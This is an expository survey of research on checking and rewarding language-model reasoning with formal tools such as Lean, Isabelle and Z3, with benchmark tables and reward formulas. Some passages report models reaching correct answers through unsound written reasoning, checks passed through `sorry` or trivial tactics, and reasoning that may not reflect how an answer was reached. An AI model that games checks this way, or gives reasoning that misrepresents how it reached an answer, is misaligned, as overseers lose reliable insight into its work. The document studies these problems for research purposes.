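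The check can catch a mistake that lies outside the arithmetic only if the formal version describes the situation correctly, as two of the solutions show. In the first, a handyman named Jason works on several projects and spends $150 on supplies. The model mistakenly subtracted the $150 twice, once from his earnings on one project and again from the total. Every calculation was correct, but the check returned "false". In the second, Sara is saving for a bicycle. The model found that she needed 1.11 months, rounded this up to two months and answered eight weeks. The check passed this solution, although the annotator's answer was 2.75 weeks. The question is so vague that 2.75 weeks is debatable too. Without the rounding, the model's own figures give about 4.4 weeks. Checking only the arithmetic would have passed both solutions.

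The annotator judged only whether the verdicts were right, but a verdict can be right by luck even when the translation is wrong. In *LeanSide* (2026), which describes a system that checks students' proofs in Lean, experts therefore scored separately whether the code preserved what the student wrote and whether the verdict was correct.

### What 3,508 answers changed

Leang and colleagues trained five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, first with SFT and then with DPO. They tested the models on eight mathematics benchmarks before and after training, using step-by-step prompting both times. After training, 29 of the 40 scores were higher, eight were the same and three were lower. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on four sets of word problems before and after training.

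| Model | MultiArith | SVAMP | GSM8K | GSM-Symbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.8 → 97.8 | 88.3 → 88.7 | 82.4 → 83.8 | 55.6 → 58.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97.8 → 98.3 | 80.7 → 81.7 | 75.9 → 77.2 | 55.8 → 59.6 |
| Llama-2-7B | 39.4 → 59.4 | 38.0 → 44.0 | 10.3 → 16.7 | 10.6 → 13.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 62.2 → 67.8 | 51.7 → 52.0 | 37.4 → 36.5 | 28.4 → 31.6 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 98.3 → 98.3 | 81.3 → 81.7 | 79.7 → 80.2 | 58.4 → 59.2 |

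Llama-2-7B, the oldest and one of the weakest of the five, gained the most. Mistral-7B lost 0.8 points on GSM8K and 1.2 on problems from MATH, even though the training questions were modeled on those two sets. The third loss was 0.15 points, for Llama-3.1-8B on olympiad problems.

Several of the smaller gains depend on the random seed. Leang and colleagues repeated the experiment with three seeds for two of the models. For Llama-3.2-3B, averaging over the seeds reduced the gain on GSM8K from 1.3 points to 0.4 and the gain on GSM-Symbolic from 3.8 to 1.2. Llama-3.1-8B's average on SVAMP was a point below its score before training. Its gain on GSM8K stayed at about 1.3 points, and its gain on GSM-Symbolic grew to 7.3, although the three runs there ranged from 58.2% to 66.8%.

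### Verification or imitation?

GPT-4o was much stronger than the models in training, so they might have improved just by imitating its answers, verified or not. Leang and colleagues tested other ways of using the data, but only with Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K:

| Training | GSM8K score (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 82.38 |
| SFT on rejected answers | 80.87 |
| SFT on verified answers | 81.55 |
| SFT on all answers | 82.23 |
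| SFT on all answers, then DPO | 79.60 |
| SFT on verified answers, then DPO | 83.75 |

Every kind of supervised fine-tuning left the model slightly worse than before, so imitation alone doesn't explain the gain. Training on verified answers beat training on rejected ones by only 0.68 points, or about nine of the 1,319 test questions. Training on all the answers beat training on the verified ones alone, perhaps because the full set was larger.

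The score rose above the starting point only after DPO, and only when SFT had used verified answers. DPO needs a verdict on which answer in a pair is better, so Lean may well have contributed. But the experiment has no comparison with pairs chosen in another way, such as by o1-mini or at random, so it can't show how much of the gain came from Lean's verdicts and how much from DPO on GPT-4o's answers in general. There is no such breakdown at all for Llama-2-7B, which started from a low level, and its 20-point gain on MultiArith could come largely from imitation.

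### Labelling formal steps to find errors in English

In Kamoi and colleagues' FoVer, the models write their steps in formal language from the start, so the steps need no translation before they are labeled. Two small general-purpose models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, solved logic problems in symbols, and Z3 tested each step as in the alarm example. Qwen also wrote Isabelle proofs for word problems of GSM8K difficulty.

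Isabelle normally stops at the first error, so Kamoi and colleagues tested each step separately. They ran the file once per step, each time replacing the proofs of all the other steps with `sorry`, which works in Isabelle as it does in Lean. Each run took about three seconds. The resulting dataset has 40,000 steps, half of them incorrect, with 20,000 from each tool.

Qwen translated the word problems into Isabelle, but its mistakes do little harm here because the verifier model receives only the formal version. In one training example, the formal statement calculates Simon's age in 2010 by adding 2010 − 2022 + 2005 to his current age, which makes no sense. A later step replaces that sum with 83. Isabelle rejects the step, and the label "incorrect" is right whatever the original problem was about.

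Testing each step separately can miss a temporary assumption that a proof never removes. For example, a proof may assume A, derive A from that assumption and present A as proved. Each step is valid given the ones before it, but the conclusion still depends on the assumption. Kamoi and colleagues therefore left out proofs by contradiction and other logic problems that use temporary assumptions.

They trained the same two models to answer "correct" or "incorrect" for each step, which took about an hour on four GPUs. A step's score is the probability that the model gives to "correct". They then tested these verifiers on ProcessBench, a set of mathematics solutions in ordinary language in which people have marked the first error. The chance that a verifier scored a correct step higher than an incorrect one, which is 50% for guessing, rose from 67.4% to 77.3% for Llama and from 75.9% to 85.8%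 for Qwen.

The other test, best-of-7, measures whether a verifier can choose a good answer. A model writes seven solutions, and the verifier selects the one whose weakest step has the highest score. The table shows how often the selected answer was right, averaged over the benchmarks in each group.

| Benchmarks | Llama, untrained | Llama, FoVer | Qwen, untrained | Qwen, FoVer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
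| Logic (2) | 48.9 | 50.6 | 54.2 | 56.6 |
| Mathematics (4) | 53.0 | 54.7 | 64.8 | 66.2 |
| Inference between sentences (2) | 47.8 | 55.6 | 58.4 | 58.4 |
| Knowledge questions without mathematics (1) | 56.8 | 54.8 | 58.0 | 60.4 |
| Sorting, tracking objects and timetables (3) | 74.0 | 80.0 | 69.7 | 70.7 |

Training on formal steps therefore carried over to English, but unevenly. The Llama verifier gained most on tasks that look nothing like its training data. For Qwen, none of the gains outside logic and mathematics were statistically significant. With the newer Qwen 3 4B, the average over five benchmarks rose by only 0.7 points, and the GSM8K score fell from 93.2% to 91.6%.

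Kamoi and colleagues think the skill transfers because a verifier gives the same two answers, "correct" and "incorrect", whether a step is in symbols or in English. In one example, a witness saw Sarah at the office from 11 am to 2 pm, but a step in the solution said she could have been at an art show at that time. The untrained Llama scored this step 0.94, while the trained verifier scored it 0.06.

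The untrained models had never practised labelling steps, so some of the improvement may come from practice with the task, whatever the source of the labels. On the non-mathematical tasks, Kamoi and colleagues also compared FoVer with verifiers trained on labels from humans or from repeated sampling. FoVer did about as well or better, at much lower cost, but the other verifiers had trained on mathematics or programming. The researchers left those verifiers out of the ProcessBench comparison, so it remains unclear whether formal labels are better than human ones for finding errors in mathematics.

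Training on formal steps can also make a verifier too strict. One solution rounded 5.444… to 5.44 in an intermediate step where the difference did not matter. The untrained model gave the step a score of 1.00, and the FoVer verifier gave it 0.68.

### Writing every step twice

LeanPRM labels English proofs directly. Its 10,634 proofs contain 152,005 labelled steps, and no human annotated any of them. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues started with about 17,800 theorems already available in Lean, so they did not have to formalize the problems. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote a proof in numbered steps for each theorem, except in an earlier part of the data, where Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the proofs. Each step paired an English sentence with the Lean code that carries it out.

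The model received no feedback from Lean while writing. Leang and colleagues used feedback to fix faulty translations, but here it would have removed the errors that the verifier is supposed to learn from. The prompts contained no instruction to make mistakes, so the errors come from real attempts at difficult theorems.

Lean then checks the code. If every step passes and a second model call confirms that the English matches the Lean code, all steps are labelled "correct". If a step fails, the second call decides whether the mathematics is wrong or only the code. It may repair faulty syntax once, without changing the argument. If the mathematics is wrong, the steps before the first failure are labelled "correct", and the failed step and all later steps are labelled "incorrect".

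For example, one theorem is that for every exponent k of at least 2 and every bound N, some number n greater than N divides the sum of the k-th powers of its divisors. The model tried n = 1. Step 4 had to show that 1 is greater than N, which is false for most N, and Lean rejected it. Step 5 correctly showed that 1 divides 1, but it is labeled "incorrect" because the proof had already failed.

In the English text of step 4, the model called this the weak point of its construction. A verifier could learn to look for such admissions instead of mathematical errors. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues removed incorrect proofs whose failing step contained phrases like "does not follow", but this proof stayed in the training data.

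### Why a failed check says less than a passed one

A step can fail in Lean even though the mathematics is sound. One proof in the original pool was meant to show that if d divides n, then 2^d − 1 divides 2^n − 1. Its third step used the fact that x − y divides x^m − y^m, which is true and enough to prove the result. But the code cited the corresponding result from Lean's library in a form that the installed version did not accept, so Lean rejected the step, and the rule marked steps 3, 4 and 5 as incorrect.

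Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 examine a sample of proofs without seeing the labels. It disputed one of the 52 proofs labelled correct, but found an error in only 27 of the 47 labelled incorrect. Even those 27 don't fully confirm the labels, because the error it found could be in a different step from the one Lean rejected.

This asymmetry follows from the way Lean works. Lean accepts a proof only if every line is valid, so a false argument rarely produces a valid proof of a fixed theorem by accident, but one wrong name or unsuitable tactic is enough to make a correct argument fail. Passes were less reliable in Leang and colleagues' pipeline, where three or five of the roughly three dozen solutions that passed were wrong. One likely reason is that GPT-4o wrote both the formal statement and the proof there, so Lean could accept a correct calculation for a misunderstood problem.

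In a second audit, Opus 5 judged individual steps that Lean had rejected, 30 from each of six error classes. Four of the classes cover problems with the code, such as applying a library result in the wrong form or rewriting an equation in the wrong direction. Opus 5 considered 23 to 28 of the 30 steps in each of these four sound. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues then removed all proofs whose first failure was in one of the four classes, which was 35.8% of the incorrect proofs in the pool.

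The other two classes were unjustified assumptions and invalid bounds, the most common mathematical errors. Their proofs stayed in the dataset, but Opus 5 judged 13 of the 30 steps sound in each class. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues explain that most of these were correct steps with faulty code, which the second model call had mistaken for mathematical errors. If that rate held across the final dataset, about 1,850 of its 4,264 incorrect proofs would have a sound step marked as their first error. The real number could be quite different, because the audit covered only two of the six mathematical classes and relied on one AI judge, which can also miss errors.

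Translation into logic can also go wrong outside mathematics. In *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (2026), a model translates arguments about computer programs into logic. The translation sometimes left out a condition from earlier in the argument, such as a limit on a variable, which can make a valid step look invalid.

The harm from these false failures depends on how the developer uses them. If a filter throws away a sound solution, the dataset gets smaller and perhaps easier. If DPO uses that solution as the worse answer in a pair, the model learns to avoid sound reasoning. A verifier trained on step labels learns to reject sound steps, and under LeanPRM's rule, one false failure also spoils the labels of all later steps.

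False passes are rarer, but `sorry` can cause them. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues did not filter `sorry` out of the original Lean code. They found one proof in the training data that contained it but was labelled correct, and they left that proof in.

### Rewarding a verifier for its labels

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues used the data to train Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with GRPO. The verifier reads only the theorem and the English steps. It writes down its reasoning, labels each step and gives an overall verdict on the proof. The reward is

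reward = 0.7 · (step score) + 0.3 · (1 if the overall verdict is right, otherwise 0).

For a correct proof, the step score is 1 if the verifier labels every step correct, and 0 otherwise. For a proof with an error,

step score = R_c · R_i,

where R_c is the share of the correct steps that the verifier labels correct, and R_i is the share of the incorrect steps that it labels incorrect. Suppose a proof has six steps, and the last two are incorrect:

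| Steps that the verifier labels incorrect | R_c | R_i | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 6 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 4, 5 and 6 | 3/4 | 1 | 0.83 |
| 6 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.65 |
| All | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |
| None | 1 | 0 | 0.00 |

Because the formula multiplies the two shares, a verifier that gives every step the same label gets a step score of zero on this proof. If the formula averaged them, that verifier would still get half. In this example, flagging the error one step too early also lowers the score less than flagging it one step too late.

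### Lean labels against human labels

For comparison, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained the same model on PRM800K, which contains about 800,000 human labels for the steps of short mathematics solutions. Both versions received 500 updates with the same settings. The table also includes Claude Fable 5.1, which received instructions but no special training. The measures differ between benchmarks, so only numbers in the same row are comparable.

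| Benchmark | Untrained Qwen3-4B | Human labels | Lean labels | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeanPRM-Bench | 48.2 | 60.3 | 74.7 | 78.3 |
| Hard2Verify | 37.1 | 63.1 | 72.8 | 86.0 |
| ProcessBench | 74.3 | 83.0 | 74.9 | 84.7 |
| PRMBench | 42.5 | 43.3 | 47.4 | 48.6 |
| IMO-GradingBench | 53.8 | 57.0 | 66.4 | 85.4 |

LeanPRM-Bench contains 200 proofs that Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues held back from training, and the score is the percentage of proofs in which the verifier labels every step correctly. The 14.4-point gap between 74.7 and 60.3 overstates the benefit of the Lean labels, because these test proofs come from the same pipeline as the training data. The gains of 9.7 points on Hard2Verify and 9.4 on IMO-GradingBench are better evidence, since other researchers built those benchmarks and people graded the IMO proofs.

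General practice in mathematics doesn't explain the improvement. When Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained the same model to solve problems, its accuracy on validation problems rose from 30.0% to 47.5%, but its score on LeanPRM-Bench barely changed, ending at 48.3%.

A better verifier doesn't necessarily choose much better proofs. Given 16 proofs of an IMO problem, the verifier trained on Lean labels picked a correct one 35.9% of the time, compared with 32.4% for a random choice. The one trained on human labels reached 33.2%. It accepted about 79% of all proofs, although only 30% were correct.

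Training on human labels gave a score 8.1 points higher on ProcessBench. The benchmark's short solutions resemble those in PRM800K, and it counts a missing justification as an error only if it makes the solution invalid, whereas LeanPRM marks any unjustified step as incorrect. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues think this difference in labeling explains most of the gap, but they have not tested it directly. In a longer training run, the number of alarms before the first marked error rose from 158 to 379, which fits their explanation. The rise could also occur if the verifier had learned from false failures to reject sound steps, and the reward's milder treatment of early alarms could add to it. Someone would have to read those early alarms to find out which explanation is right.

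The experiment also doesn't show how much of the gain is due to Lean. LeanPRM consists of full proofs, while PRM800K consists of solutions with short answers, so the two verifiers differed in the kind of text they were trained on as well as in the source of the labels. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues did not train a verifier on the same proofs with labels from a language model. Such labels could rival Lean's, because Claude Opus 5, given only instructions, scored 80.3% on LeanPRM-Bench, 5.6 points more than the verifier trained on Lean's labels.

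## Can a model be trained to make every step of its reasoning checkable?

A model can learn to give correct answers without learning to give valid reasons for them. In *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries*, Chen, Zhou and Zhang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose model with 7 billion parameters, on logic puzzles using GRPO with an outcome reward. They tested it on the hard part of ProverQA, a collection in which a language model writes the stories and the theorem prover Prover9 checks the logic. Training raised the share of correct answers from 46.0% to 91.31%. The sound-reasoning rate, the share of outputs with both a correct answer and valid written reasoning, rose only from 9.0% to 21.97%. After training, about three in four correct answers therefore came with faulty reasoning.

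The faults are easy to overlook. In one puzzle, the model correctly inferred that a character called Miracle was not self-centred, then took this to mean that Miracle was selfless. The puzzle treats these as separate properties, and the answer also depended on whether Miracle was a leader. In another, Alvaro faced adversity and either stayed motivated or pursued goals. The model concluded that Alvaro had overcome the challenge, which did not follow from the premises.

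### One record per step

Chen, Zhou and Zhang's remedy is PRoSFI, short for Process Reward over Structured Formal Intermediates. The model first reasons in English and then summarizes its argument as a list of records, one for each step. A record has four fields:

- an identifier, so that later steps can refer to this one
- the dependencies, which are the premises and earlier steps that it uses
- the conclusion, written as a formula
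- the name of the logical rule that leads to the conclusion

One of the paper's examples has four premises, each with a formula next to the English sentence:

- h1: If Hattie stands up for her principles, she gains community respect.
- h2: If Candy stands up for her principles, she gains community respect.
- h3: Hattie has moral courage.
- h4: Everyone who has moral courage stands up for their principles.

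The question is whether the statement "Hattie does not gain community respect" is true or false. After training, the model's first record was this:

```json
{
  "id": "s1",
  "dependencies": ["h3", "h4"],
  "conclusion": "stands_up_for_principles Hattie",
  "rule": "Universal Instantiation + Modus Ponens"
}
```

The second record cites h1 and s1 and concludes that the statement is false.

A program turns each record into a separate problem for Lean or a solver such as Z3. For the first record, a solver receives h3, h4 and the negated conclusion, "Hattie does not stand up for her principles". These cannot all be true, so the step passes. The second step also passes, because h1, the conclusion of s1 and "Hattie does not gain community respect" cannot all be true. If the second record had cited h2, the premise about Candy, instead of h1, the solver would have found a counterexample in which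 Hattie stands up for her principles but does not gain respect.

The model only has to state what follows from what, and the formal tool checks it, so the model doesn't need to write a proof. But a solver's test ignores the fourth field, which names the inference rule. The second record can therefore pass even though it names only modus ponens, the rule that leads from P and "if P then Q" to Q, and the conclusion also requires a double negation. The test also doesn't force the model to take small steps. PRoSFI allows up to four dependencies per record, so a single record citing h1, h3 and h4 could cover Hattie's whole argument and still pass.

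### What the reward favours

The reward has four levels:

| Output | Reward |
|---|---|
| The answer is right and every step passes | 1.0 |
| The answer is right but at least one step fails | 0.3 |
| The format is right but the answer is wrong | 0.1 |
| The program cannot read the records | 0 |

Suppose four solutions to the same puzzle earn rewards of 1.0, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1. Their mean is 0.425, and GRPO gives them advantages of about 1.68, −0.37, −0.37 and −0.95. Training then discourages the two solutions that reach the right answer through a failed step, though less strongly than it discourages the one with the wrong answer.

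The effect reverses if no solution in the group passes completely. Rewards of 0.3, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 give advantages of 1, 1, −1 and −1, so training reinforces solutions that have right answers but failed steps. On puzzles that the model cannot yet prove, PRoSFI works like an outcome reward. Unlike a strict step reward, it still gives the model something to learn from.

For these puzzles, a fully verified solution cannot have the wrong answer, because it derives either the statement or its negation from the premises, and consistent premises never entail both. The answer key is needed only to grade solutions that fail verification.

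Training used 769 puzzles, with eight solutions per puzzle in each round, and took about 14 hours on eight GPUs. The formal tools run only after the model has finished writing.

### Results on three sets of puzzles

Chen, Zhou and Zhang compared PRoSFI with the outcome reward on ProverQA-Hard and on ProverQA-Extra, a set of 128 harder puzzles that they generated. They also tried a more direct approach, in which the model wrote a complete Lean proof after its English reasoning. The table shows percentages.

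| Training | Hard: correct answers | Hard: sound reasoning | Extra: correct answers | Extra: sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | 91.31 | 21.97 | 86.96 | 11.87 |
| Complete Lean proofs | 92.29 | 33.11 | 83.15 | 10.45 |
| PRoSFI | 92.97 | 76.07 | 91.94 | 56.10 |

PRoSFI more than tripled the rate of sound reasoning on the Hard set without reducing accuracy. But on the Extra set, more than a third of all outputs still had a correct answer with unsound reasoning.

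When the model wrote Lean directly, only 13.77% of outputs on the Hard set and 4.35% on the Extra set earned the full reward. The proofs that Lean accepted were often a single call to `simp`, a tactic that simplifies a goal automatically, so they had little to do with the steps in the English text. Chen, Zhou and Zhang write that both accuracy and soundness fell compared with the outcome reward, but their table shows this only for the Extra set. On the Hard set, accuracy rose by about one point and soundness by about 11.

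Despite this failure, models of this size can write Lean. The 7-billion-parameter provers that Kim and Yun trained with tactic-level rewards do, but they had already learned from large numbers of formal proofs. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had to learn to write Lean while it was learning to solve the puzzles.

The third test used Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver has to work out who is which. The model trained on puzzles with three to seven people and was tested on puzzles with two to eight. Depending on the number of people, the sound-reasoning rate ranged from 48% to 69% with the outcome reward and from 81% to 91% with PRoSFI. On eight-person puzzles, which were larger than any in training, PRoSFI raised the rate from 47.94% to 80.94% and accuracy from 94.25% to 97.38%.

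The outcome reward did much less damage here than on ProverQA. One likely reason is that guesses are rarely correct, since a problem with eight people has 256 possible answers, compared with two for a true-or-false question.

### How solid is the 76%?

GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, judged whether each of the thousands of arguments behind these rates was valid. Chen, Zhou and Zhang checked its verdicts on ten outputs from each method. They agreed with all ten verdicts on the outcome-trained model's outputs. For PRoSFI, they found the judge slightly too strict because it flagged an unnecessary premise in one argument and a misnamed rule in another.

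Five of those ten PRoSFI outputs contained an invalid deduction, a high share for a model with a sound-reasoning rate of 76.07%. The ten may have come from the Extra set, or the researchers may have picked them for their errors. A larger random sample would show how far the judge can be trusted.

The Hard set has only 64 puzzles, each attempted 16 times. PRoSFI's lead of 1.66 points in accuracy amounts to 17 of 1,024 outputs and could be chance, but its lead of 54 points in soundness is too large to be chance.

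The two models may also have read different prompts. According to the paper's main text, the outcome-trained model saw the formal premises too, but the prompt in the appendix contains only English sentences. If the appendix is right, some of the gap could come from the formulas in the other model's prompt rather than from the reward.

Those formulas also make the task easier than most real tasks. The dataset supplies a correct formula for every premise and for both possible answers, so the model only has to combine existing vocabulary and cannot mistranslate a premise.

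Finally, the solver checks the records but not the English reasoning that precedes them, so a model could reason badly in English and still write records that pass. Chen, Zhou and Zhang point out that the records may leave out part of the argument, which is why they measured soundness separately from the reward.

### When the model writes its own premises

Ali, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed some of this help in *Rewarding Novel Deductions*. With their method, SPRING, the model itself translates a puzzle's clues into formulas, then alternates between English explanations and formal steps. Z3 checks the formal steps against the model's translation of the clues.

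A misread clue can therefore let a wrong deduction pass. To guard against this, Z3 first tests whether the translated clues lead to exactly one answer, and the model gets a smaller reward if they don't. The test catches a missing clue if its absence makes a second answer possible, but not a mistranslation that leads to a single wrong answer. On ZebraLogic, a set of puzzles about who lives in which house, one of the trained models got 184 of 700 puzzles wrong, and Z3 had found no inconsistency in 84 of those.

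SPRING also addresses a weakness of step checks in general, which is that a step can be valid and useless. After deriving B in the alarm example, a model could write "therefore B" ten more times, and every line would pass. Ali and colleagues call a step novel if it follows from the clues but not from the earlier steps alone, and if it does not just restate a clue. The step from B to C is novel because it needs the premise B → C. The total reward is

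reward = 0.15 · parsed + 0.10 · format + 0.60 · accuracy + (0.5 + 0.5 · accuracy) · (0.40 · novelty + 0.30 · consistency − 0.15 · contradictions).

Here "parsed" is 1 if the program can read the formulas, and "consistency" measures whether the steps are compatible with the final answer. The second half of the formula applies only if the clues have a solution, and a wrong answer halves it.

The novelty term made a large difference. Qwen3-4B-Thinking solved 73.71% of the ZebraLogic puzzles with the full SPRING reward, 67.28% with the better of two outcome-only rewards and 61.42% with SPRING minus the novelty term. Without that term, the model also averaged 35 steps per solved puzzle instead of 22. The share of valid steps barely reflected this difference, since 98% of readable steps were valid without the term and 99% with the full method.

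### "Uncertain" is harder to check than "true"

Chen, Zhou and Zhang removed all puzzles whose answer was "Uncertain", meaning that neither the statement nor its negation follows from the premises. PRoSFI rewards a chain of deductions that ends in the answer, and no such chain can end in "Uncertain".

*VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) kept the cases where the answer is "unknown". For every question, its model argues separately that the statement is true, that it is false and that the premises leave it open. The first two arguments include a Lean proof if the model judges that it has one. Each argument earns its own reward, which GRPO applies only to that argument's tokens. The third earns no reward from Lean, because a failed proof does not show that no proof exists. The reward for "unknown" therefore depends on the answer key and on whether the model's verdicts agree with each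 other. In puzzles simple enough for Z3, two runs of the solver could confirm "unknown" directly.

VeriLogic's results also show that little of a gain may come from the reward. Before any training, Qwen3-8B's accuracy over six datasets was 80.70% on the plain questions and 90.00% when it received them in Lean. GRPO raised accuracy to 92.70% with an outcome reward, and to 91.94% with random rewards. Separate rewards for the three arguments brought it to 93.67%. The full system, which could also revise failed proofs up to three times using Lean's error messages, reached 96.53%. These figures all count correct answers, so they don't measure how often the reasoning was sound.

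"False" can also cause trouble, because its meaning varies between datasets. *Conflict-Aware Fusion* (Bao, Fu and Witbrock, 2025) used puzzles with closed-world reasoning, in which a statement counts as false whenever nobody can derive it. In the same way, if a train timetable lists no train at 3 am, there is none. Lean uses classical logic, in which a statement is false only if its negation has a proof.

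In one puzzle, Anne is green or blue. Green people are cold, and so are blue people. Cold people are rough, rough people are young, and young people are nice, so Anne is nice. Without the last rule, the answer key changes to "false", because the remaining rules don't imply that Anne is nice. But they don't rule it out either, so Lean can prove neither "Anne is nice" nor "Anne is not nice".

Bao and colleagues translated 187 questions into Lean and compared its verdicts with the labels:

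| Version of the puzzle | "True" labels confirmed by Lean | "False" labels confirmed by Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 28 of 29 | 12 of 32 |
| Redundant rule deleted | 42 of 42 | (no such questions) |
| Essential rule deleted | 22 of 22 | 0 of 20 |
| Contradictory fact added | 12 of 12 | 18 of 30 |
| All | 104 of 105 (99.0%) | 30 of 82 (36.6%) |

Lean made no logical error in the 20 questions with a deleted rule, but it applied a different definition of "false" from the dataset's. Using its verdicts as the reward would therefore give a model nothing for answers that the dataset counts as correct. Bao and colleagues propose using Lean only for "true" answers and, for "false" ones, a simple program that applies the rules until nothing new follows. That program supplied the reward in their experiments, and they have not yet trained a model with Lean in the training loop.

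The last row before the total should be read with caution, because any conclusion follows from contradictory premises. Given A → B, A and "not B", GPT-4o often identified the conflict and then concluded B anyway. Bao and colleagues count this as a failure because they want a model to stop when the premises conflict. But B follows from A → B and A, so a solver would accept the step.

### Checking prose about taxes and medicine

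Most text does not state its premises as formulas. *Safe* (2025) describes a method that translates the steps of a mathematics solution into Lean statements. For example, when a step transforms an inequality, the old inequality becomes the premise and the new one becomes the goal. The prompt lets the translating model mark a step as needing no check or as beyond Lean's abilities, so some steps may stay unchecked.

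*VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) extends this checking beyond mathematics to questions about tax law and biomedical research. The system translates each step of an English argument into a formula and uses Z3 to test whether the step follows from what the system has already accepted. If it doesn't, a language model looks for a supporting premise in the question, the source document or common sense. A second call to a language model can judge whether the premise is acceptable.

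In one example, Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with a parent, Bob. The source document grants benefits to children who are under 21 and live with their parent. One step of the argument is that Charlie is at most 18 in 2023. Nothing accepted so far connects a birth year with an age, so the system adds the common-sense premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth. With this bridging premise, Z3 confirms the step.

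The incorrect step "Charlie is at most 15" is compatible with the premise that Charlie is at most 18, since anyone who is at most 15 is also at most 18. Feng and colleagues write that the system would report a contradiction, but Z3 would find only that the step does not follow. The system would then search for another premise to support the step, which would fail only if the system found none or the judge rejected what it found. Whether a step passes therefore depends largely on the premises. On the tax questions, the judge found 93.5% of the premises from the text well grounded and 83.9% of the common-sense premises acceptable.

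Few arguments passed. The table shows the results for solutions by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in per cent.

| Dataset | Arguments that passed | Correct answers among those | Correct answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter (generated puzzles) | 45.2 | 94.1 | 75.8 |
| BioASQ (biomedical research) | 25.3 | 84.3 | 81.4 |
| SARA (US tax law) | 15.2 | 87.0 | 80.0 |

A pass was good evidence of a correct answer on the puzzles but added only about three points on the biomedical questions, where three quarters of the arguments failed. Arguments most often failed because the system could find no sufficient premise for a step. These figures measure whether the answers were right, not how many of the arguments that passed were valid in English.

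Feng and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on arguments by Claude that had passed verification. Compared with training on randomly chosen arguments, this raised accuracy from 78.5% to 79.7% on BioASQ and from 47.3% to 51.1% on ProofWriter. They attribute the gain to the larger share of correct answers among verified arguments, so selecting arguments with an answer key, where one exists, might have worked as well. They then used DPO, a form of preference training, on pairs of one passing and one failing argument. This raised the share of arguments that passed from 22.9% to 26.8% on BioASQ and from 23.2% to 27.8% on ProofWriter, but accuracy hardly changed. They report no training results for tax law.

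### Choosing among several answers

A step check can also improve answers without changing the model. When there are several solutions to one problem, the usual method is majority voting, which picks the most common final answer. *Don't Trust* (Zhou, Staats and colleagues, 2024) counts only solutions that pass a formal check. A language model writes 64 solutions to each mathematics problem, and each solution goes through ten attempts at translation into Isabelle. A solution passes if any of the ten attempts succeeds. If none of the 64 passes, all of them are counted. On the grade-school problems of GSM8K, this method beat plain majority voting by more than 12%.

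Making ten attempts also raises the chance that a wrong solution passes because of a bad translation. If a problem asks for a positive x and the translation drops the word "positive", an answer of ±2 may pass where only 2 is right. Zhou and colleagues therefore filter the translations. They replace the goal with "False" and discard the translation if Isabelle can still prove "False", since the premises must then be contradictory. They also ask the language model whether the translation matches the problem, but this check can reject good translations and accept bad ones.

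Chen, Zhou and Zhang had their trained model write several solutions and picked one that passed every step check, if there was one. PRoSFI suits this method because its outputs already contain formulas. The rate of sound reasoning rose steadily with the number of solutions. Taking a majority vote over more solutions did not help the outcome-trained model, because agreement on an answer is not evidence that the argument for it is valid.

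### A valid argument may not be the model's own

Even if every step is valid and the English matches the formulas, the text may not describe how the model arrived at its answer. The outcome-trained model answered 91% of the hard puzzles correctly but gave a sound argument for only 22%, so it must have reached many of those answers by some means other than valid written deductions. A model trained with PRoSFI could still find an answer in the same way and then construct a proof of it.

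In *VeriLogic*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues had models answer immediately, without writing any reasoning, which gives a rough idea of how much the reasoning contributes. The accuracy of the untrained Qwen3-8B fell from 90.00% to 69.03%. The reasoning evidently helped with many questions, but the model could answer more than two thirds of the questions without it. When the model did write an argument for one of those, the argument may have played no part in the answer.

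A valid derivation from the premises holds however the model found it, so someone who only wants to know whether Hattie gains respect can ignore this. It matters to someone who reads the reasoning to predict how the model will behave on other questions, or to find out whether a bias influenced the answer. That reader needs a different kind of test, such as adding a misleading hint to the question and checking whether the written reasoning mentions the hint when the answer changes. A solver can't do this because it receives only formulas taken from the finished text.

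## What does a passed check establish?

When Lean accepts a proof, the formal conclusion follows from the definitions, premises and axioms in the code. This doesn't show that the accompanying English text is correct. The text may state a different theorem, and its argument may be wrong even if the theorem is right.

Lean's basic rules are a minor worry. Logicians already knew that Lean's logic is free of contradictions if and only if the same is true of ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, with the added assumption that there are infinitely many inaccessible cardinals. These are infinite sets so large that ZFC alone cannot prove they exist. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) strengthens this link by showing that Lean can prove a statement about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers if and only if this extended set theory can.

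The larger doubts concern everything around the rules. One test case is OpenAI's collection of 722 mathematics papers, released on October 6, 2026. Each paper names "OpenAI" as its author, and the company's models spent an average of three hours on each result, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). A sign error has since forced the retraction of three papers that had no Lean code. In a post about the collection on the Xena blog, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard lists four questions to ask before relying on Lean's check of a theorem. The table pairs them with the failures they are meant to catch.

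| Question | Possible failure | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Does the formal statement match the text? | The code proves a different, weaker or trivial theorem | Someone who can read Lean compares the two, including every new definition |
| Does the code compile? | The proof is incomplete, or works only in an older version of Lean | Build the code in an isolated environment |
| Does the proof use only the stated axioms? | The proof has a gap or an extra assumption | Print the axioms it depends on |
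| Does a second checker agree? | The first checker has a bug | Recheck with up-to-date independent checkers |

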